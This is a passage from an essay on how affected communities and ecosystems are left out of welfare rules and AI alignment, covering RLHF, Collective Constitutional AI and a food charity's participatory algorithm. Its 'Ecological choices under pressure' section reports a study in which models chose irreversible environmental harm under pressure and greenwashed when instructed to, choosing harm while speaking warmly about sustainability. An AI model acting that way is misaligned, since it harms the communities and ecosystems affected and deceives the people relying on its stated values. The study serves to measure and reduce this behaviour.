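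Strang presents her idea as a thought experiment, so there are no results to judge it by. The speakers could also all make the same mistake. If eels and trout need different flows, someone must still decide how much each species counts.

Under either arrangement, publishing predictions in advance would help other people see when the guardians were mistaken. Before a council decided on a permit, the guardians could state what they expected to happen to the eels, the water's clarity and the cultural health scores, and what result would show they were wrong. The experts on the Bridge River made predictions of this kind, which is why later fish counts could contradict some of them.

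### What one river can show

The Whanganui case shows that a legislature can recognise a river as one of those whose welfare counts without first agreeing on how to measure that welfare. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of doing so, because Parliament created the legal person, the guardians and the strategy group together. Even if the river clearly improved, it would be unclear which of them had helped.

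The settlement also followed more than a century of pressure from people with an unbroken relationship to the river. If a government copied the Act for a river without such a community, the river would have two guardians, but there might be nobody with the knowledge or standing to tell them they were wrong. Strauss does not claim that her findings apply to other legal systems or cultures. The Cultural Health Index has a somewhat broader basis of four catchments, but all four are in New Zealand.

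## AI systems and the communities missing from their data

Two people are officially appointed to speak for the Whanganui River. Nobody has a comparable role when a company trains a language model, although people may later ask that model how to share out water, land or food. Morris and Peng argue in *Beyond Human Values* that the usual training methods account only for human preferences, harms to humans and human oversight. Animals and ecosystems then matter only to the extent that humans speak up for them, and people missing from the data are in much the same position.

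### How a language model acquires a welfare function

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and the model picks up attitudes common in that text. Morris and Peng point out that such text tends to present animals as commodities and ecosystems as providers of services to people. They cite studies in which models' answers to ethical questions about animals overwhelmingly favoured human interests. A fishing village that has published nothing appears in the text only as outsiders have described it.

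Developers then adjust the model with ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers to the same request. Developers pool these choices and train the model to give the kinds of answers raters prefer.

This procedure involves all five choices behind a welfare function, even if nobody writes them down. The raters are the people who count, and their picks are the indicator. The scale is limited because a single pick shows which answer a rater prefers but not how much is at stake. Each rater's weight is the number of picks they supply, and pooling the picks is the aggregation rule.

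In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show that, under their assumptions, a model trained on pooled ratings has the same average effect on people as a simpler procedure that draws a rater at random for each request and follows that rater's choice. If 20 of 1,000 raters come from fishing villages and everyone rates equally often, the procedure follows a villager's choice on 2% of requests, or on none if the villages have no raters.

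A model's answers may not reflect at all how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose an answer gives 98 people 1 point each and takes 100 points from each of two others, and raters always pick what they prefer. The total falls by 102, but the model gives that answer about 98% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a rule can lose almost all of the achievable total welfare. However, in the four sets of real preferences they examined, they did not generally find a minority with strong preferences opposed by a majority with weak ones.

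### Whose views the data cover thinly

One of those four sets is Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset of people's choices between language models' answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 of its participants and calculated how each would fare under several training rules. Under ordinary RLHF, some would be worse off than if the model had picked its answers at random. Being in the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a person benefits. The researchers inferred welfare entirely from people's choices, with each answer reduced to 15 features, and didn't observe how the people were doing.

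Nobody can make even this calculation for people outside the pool. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, point out that models learn from text by huge numbers of people who have no say in how the models behave. Researchers have had to start separate projects to collect data and preferences from speakers of languages with little text online. These speakers are missing from the data much as families without phones are missing from programmes that use phone records to find the poor.

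Ecosystems also get little coverage. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) reports that only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life, ecological systems or environmental sustainability. AI research on the environment also relies heavily on satellite images and focuses less on soil health and species interactions, which are harder to observe. Satellite images can show a river's width, for example, but not whether eels still reach its upper streams.

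### A food charity whose stakeholders built the rule

An early attempt to give affected people more control involved a much simpler system than a language model. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue uses volunteer drivers to take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping 23 charity staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations design a rule for recommending recipients.

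Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations, which differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other features. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, then chose whether the fitted model or the written rule should represent them. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the organisations, and Borda's points method combines the rankings.

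The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They therefore influenced the weights at two levels, while the researchers chose the voting method and narrowed the list of features from earlier interviews.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished rule on 1,760 past donations and compared it with what staff had actually done.

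| Measure | Staff | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (0 = all equal, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

A random draw scored 32 on inequality, so the more equal distribution is weak evidence that the participants' judgement helped. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because a random draw would not favour them. However, the test took place on paper. It allowed for opening hours and types of food, but not for the need to find a volunteer for each trip, which the staff had faced.

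The pantries' clients, who would eat the food, took no part. Pantry staff spoke for them because the charity had no contact details for the clients, and the researchers thought the clients knew too little about its operations to judge the trade-offs. Pantry staff might misjudge their clients, as the charity's staff misjudged some volunteers in the same study. The charity's staff had commonly assumed that volunteers would put short drives first, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in a later version.

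### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried involving the public in training a language model. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the developer trains the model on the results.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted on statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement as

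share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

and kept those that scored above about 0.72. As in the river indices that multiply their indicators, one low value pulls the result down. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. A statement with 95% support in A and 60% in B scores 0.57 and fails, although 83% of all participants agree with it. One with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

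*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process more democratic than earlier methods but still a kind of majority rule. The product limits the majority's power, but only for groups that the software detects. If 30 members of a 700-person group come from fishing villages and all oppose a statement, support in that group can still be 96%.

The researchers also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably removed some of the people least represented in training text. Huang and colleagues recommend more education and more time for discussion in communities with little experience of such systems.

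They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's principles and the other used the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models at the time. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. The difference was relatively large for disability, which makes sense because the public's constitution specifically asked for answers that suit disabled people.

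The model trained on the public's principles nevertheless gave answers to opinion questions that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People who aren't neutral themselves can still want a neutral assistant, so a model that matches their opinions may not follow their wishes.

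A more direct test would check whether the model follows each principle, but Huang and colleagues had no measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. The public had also supplied no weights for conflicts between principles, so the training left the model to settle them. For example, one principle is to give clear and concise answers and others are to be balanced, but a short answer about a dam may have to leave out someone's side.

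### Total welfare as a sum over effects

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to make the weights explicit. They describe each decision by its features and write person *n*'s preferences as a list of numbers, *θ*ₙ, which says how much that person gains from a little more of each feature. Another list, the impact *ψ*, records how much more of each feature the model delivers, on average, than it would by choosing at random. The person's welfare from the model is

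*U*ₙ = *θ*ₙ₁*ψ*₁ + *θ*ₙ₂*ψ*₂ + …

and total welfare is *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + …, where the *w*'s are the weights on people. Since every *U*ₙ is linear in *ψ*, so is the total.

This is useful because a model's internal settings affect welfare in a complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Finding the best impact is then a standard problem. They also prove that a planner can start from a chosen impact and work back to settings that produce it, exactly or as closely as desired.

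Suppose a model decides on two equally common kinds of request, one to leave water in a river for fish and the other to send water to crops. Always approving one kind gives an impact of 0.25 on that feature, because that kind makes up half of all requests and a random choice would approve half of that kind. Always refusing it gives −0.25.

| Person | Gain from water for fish | Gain from water for crops | Welfare if the model favours both | Welfare if it favours only crops |
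|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | −1 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Fisher | 6 | −1 | 1.25 | −1.75 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2.00 | −0.50 |

When the data include both people's preferences, weighted equally, the best model favours both uses. If they include only the farmer's, the best model favours only crops. The planner then reports a gain of 1.25, while the fisher loses 1.75.

The method also allows floors, such as a rule that nobody may end up worse off than under random choices. A floor works like extra weight on whoever would otherwise fall below it, so it suits a planner who shares the public's aversion to inequality. In the Community Alignment data, floors protected the participants who fared worst but lowered the average somewhat. In the example, a floor at zero rules out the model that favours only crops, but nobody can write the fisher's floor without her *θ*. The theorem requires a preference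 list for every person who counts, so it cannot supply missing lists.

However, it would make adding people later easier. Once analysts know a model's impact, they can use the formula to calculate a newly surveyed community's welfare without testing the model again. This works only if the features include what the community cares about, and no feature in the table represents kinship with the river.

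Even complete records would not close the gap between the formula and measured welfare. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a sum of stated preferences may fail to track welfare. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. A system that allocates water would then follow rules that water users had agreed on, but someone would still have to invite the fisher to the negotiation.

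### Letting models answer for absent people

A developer who can't reach a community might ask a language model to answer as its members would. The food-donation project tested a modest version of this idea by using a model fitted to each participant to vote in that person's place. Lee and colleagues had 14 participants judge 50 new pairs of organisations. Each participant's model matched that person's choices on 83% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

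Individual accuracy ranged from 94% for one pantry employee to 56% for one volunteer, whose vote would have been close to a coin toss. The models predicted the two staff members best (92%) and the five volunteers worst (77%), although with so few people the difference may be due to chance.

Participants also cared about more than accuracy. One shelter director chose his own written rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions. One staff member stressed travel time when choosing between pairs, but poverty and income when writing a rule. A simulation that perfectly copied either her choices or her rule would have left out part of what she thought.

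Each of these stand-ins had learned from dozens of its owner's answers, whereas a language model simulating the residents of an unrecorded village has to rely on what outsiders wrote about similar places. Researchers would need interviews to check such a simulation. They could interview 50 residents, compare their answers with the simulated ones, and use the simulation for the rest of the village only if the match was close.

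Simulating more people doesn't remove errors that the simulated people share. Suppose three neighbours agree on every question and each has a stand-in that predicts their answer correctly 80% of the time. If the stand-ins make independent mistakes, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. If one language model simulates all three and makes the same mistakes for each, the vote is right only 80% of the time, even with a thousand simulated neighbours.

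### Whether consultation shares control

Critics object that a developer can consult the public and still keep all the power. Morris and Peng compare Anthropic's constitution with Ecuador's, which lets any person or community bring a claim on nature's behalf. Ecuadorian courts heard at least twelve such cases between 2008 and 2016 and upheld nine. Anthropic wrote and enforces its own constitution, and Morris and Peng see no way for outsiders to contest it.

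The 2023 public exercise changed who supplied the principles but not who enforced them. The researchers chose the population, the voting platform and the final wording. They also kept 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues more generally that aligning AI is a problem of governance. On this view, one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and how affected communities can challenge its objectives. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected by the system have the least opportunity to correct it.

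Defenders can reply that somebody makes these decisions anyway. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already weights people through the choice of raters, and that stating the weights openly lets others dispute them. Huang and colleagues listed their design decisions and published the votes. In the food-donation project, participants' votes fed directly into every recommendation, although a staff member would still make the final choice. *Positive Alignment* goes further and proposes spreading oversight among many institutions, so that no single company decides what flourishing means.

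The reply justifies consulting communities rather than not consulting them, but it does not answer the objection about control. Publishing the weights helps a community only if the community can do something about them. A practical test is whether it could make the developer change or withdraw the system. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues describe such a right.

### Ecological choices under pressure

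Researchers can test what a language model does when a river's interests conflict with a target, even though the river cannot state its principles. Northen and Wang reported such a test in *Beyond the greenwash* in October 2026. Language models usually choose to protect nature in simple dilemmas, so the researchers wanted to know whether the models would still do so under pressure.

The researchers wrote 40 operational decisions. In 22 of them, an option would do irreversible harm for a short-term gain, and at least one other option would benefit everyone. The researchers posed every decision at six levels of pressure and counted how often a model chose the irreversible harm. They tested an open model, Qwen3-30B, and three versions they had trained further on texts about outcomes that are good for people, nature and AI systems together. These texts included 198 adapted evaluations of World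 Bank projects.

| Pressure | Original model | Light extra training | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mentions a performance target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One metric is the only goal | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat to decommission the model | 14% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 64% | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Maximum | 77% | 5% | 18% | 32% |

The original model looked entirely safe without pressure but chose irreversible harm in 17 of the 22 cases under maximum pressure. All the extra training helped a great deal without making the models refuse everything. Every version went ahead in 16 other scenarios where that was correct, such as controlling crop pests.

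The most intensively trained of the three versions unexpectedly held up worst. This finding is less certain than the finding that training helps, because the researchers ran each test once and the gap at maximum pressure is six scenarios. Updating the software that ran the original model lowered its average across the pressure levels from 0.250 to 0.196, and the three trained versions differed by only 0.082. Northen and Wang therefore compare the versions only within one software setup.

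The researchers also told the models to talk warmly about sustainability while basing their decisions on the business figure. With no other pressure, the original model then chose irreversible harm in 91% of cases. The lightly trained version barely changed, as its average rose from 0.004 to 0.068. A single instruction could therefore turn the original model from good behaviour to greenwashing, but not the lightly trained version.

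Northen and Wang also ran the test on 21 deployed models, recording answers in a different way. The models' averages ranged from 0 to 0.927, and the best seven scored 0.232 or less. Eleven models gave a usable rating of their own concern for people, nature and AI, but six of those ratings did not match the models' choices. The ranking should be treated with caution, partly because AI models generated the scenarios under human direction. The project used Anthropic's Claude models throughout, and Claude models were among the best scorers.

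The test shows whether a model keeps to a choice the scenario writers consider sound, which is narrower than whether it cares about ecosystems. At the higher levels, the user tells the model to disregard side effects, so a harmful choice may partly reflect obedience. The main scenarios also always included an option that was good for everyone, which most decisions about dams don't. In a separate set where helping one party could harm another, the two trained versions Northen and Wang tested made the choice counted as harmful in 31% of cases, even without pressure. Training a model to look for solutions that benefit everyone doesn't teach it how much weight to give each party when no such solution exists.

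### Proposals that await measurement

Several proposals from 2026 would supply a broader objective. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, would judge AI systems by six dimensions of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Their overall score is a weighted sum,

*F* = *ω*₁*PW* + *ω*₂*EW* + *ω*₃*FW* + *ω*₄*RW* + *ω*₅*SW* + *ω*₆*PLW*

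in which the weights add up to 1. They also define a "Return on Flourishing" as the change in *F* divided by the resources spent.

Ruan and colleagues want safeguards so that gains on one dimension cannot hide serious losses on another. Like any weighted sum, *F* lets gains offset losses, so the safeguards would have to be separate floors. Dividing by cost can also favor a small project over one that would do far more good. A project that adds 2 points for a cost of 1 has a higher return than one that adds 50 points for a cost of 40, even when there is enough money for the second.

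Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or tried the framework in the field, and they do not consider it ready for training AI systems. They describe a related benchmark that has scored 28 models on seven dimensions of flourishing, but it rates the models' answers rather than readers' lives.

Pérez-Ortiz proposes "planet-centered AI", which would treat the limits of ecosystems as design constraints and judge AI systems by their long-term effects on whole systems. For self-driving cars, the result depends on which emissions are counted. In the research Pérez-Ortiz cites, automation cut a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average. But self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones when manufacturing, infrastructure and extra travel are included.

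The proposal includes the testable claim that AI systems designed without regard to systemic consequences are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. Testing it would require an agreed measure of instability and a comparison with systems designed with those consequences in mind. Pérez-Ortiz gives examples consistent with the claim but does not test it.

Morris and Peng suggest adding "Earth feedback" to human ratings, drawn from planetary limits, climate models, Indigenous knowledge, product life-cycle data and environmental sensors. They accept that combining carbon levels, extinctions and water shortages into one training signal requires value judgements. A reader of their proposal asked whether the Earth wants to stay the same or to change, a question that even detailed sensor data on a basin's condition does not answer.

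These frameworks list what to measure but have no results yet, while Northen and Wang have results for a narrow set of choices. Researchers could combine the two by using the pressure test to check whether a model trained on one of the broader objectives still follows it when a user demands profit.

### How people fare after deployment

Some researchers have measured how people respond to AI systems already in use, and the results show why such measurement matters. Pérez-Ortiz cites an audit of Twitter/X, which found that its engagement-based ranking algorithm amplified hostile content and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ruan and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that differed in how much they flattered users. People with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting others in person and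 were more likely to return to the chatbot, and a company that judged its product by return visits would have counted this as a success.

Both studies concerned users of systems that were not built through a participatory process. Ruan and colleagues find relatively little research on the causal effect of chatbots on flourishing in general. Lee and colleagues evaluated their system only on past donations and left use in the field for later. Huang and colleagues relied on standard tests and raters' opinions. Neither project measured how an affected community fared after the system it helped build went into use.

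Such a study would be fairly simple for the food charity. The charity could use the participants' rule in randomly chosen districts and let staff decide in the others. After a few months, researchers could ask pantry clients in both groups of districts how often they had gone without a meal. They would have to do this at the pantries, since the charity has no contact details for the clients.
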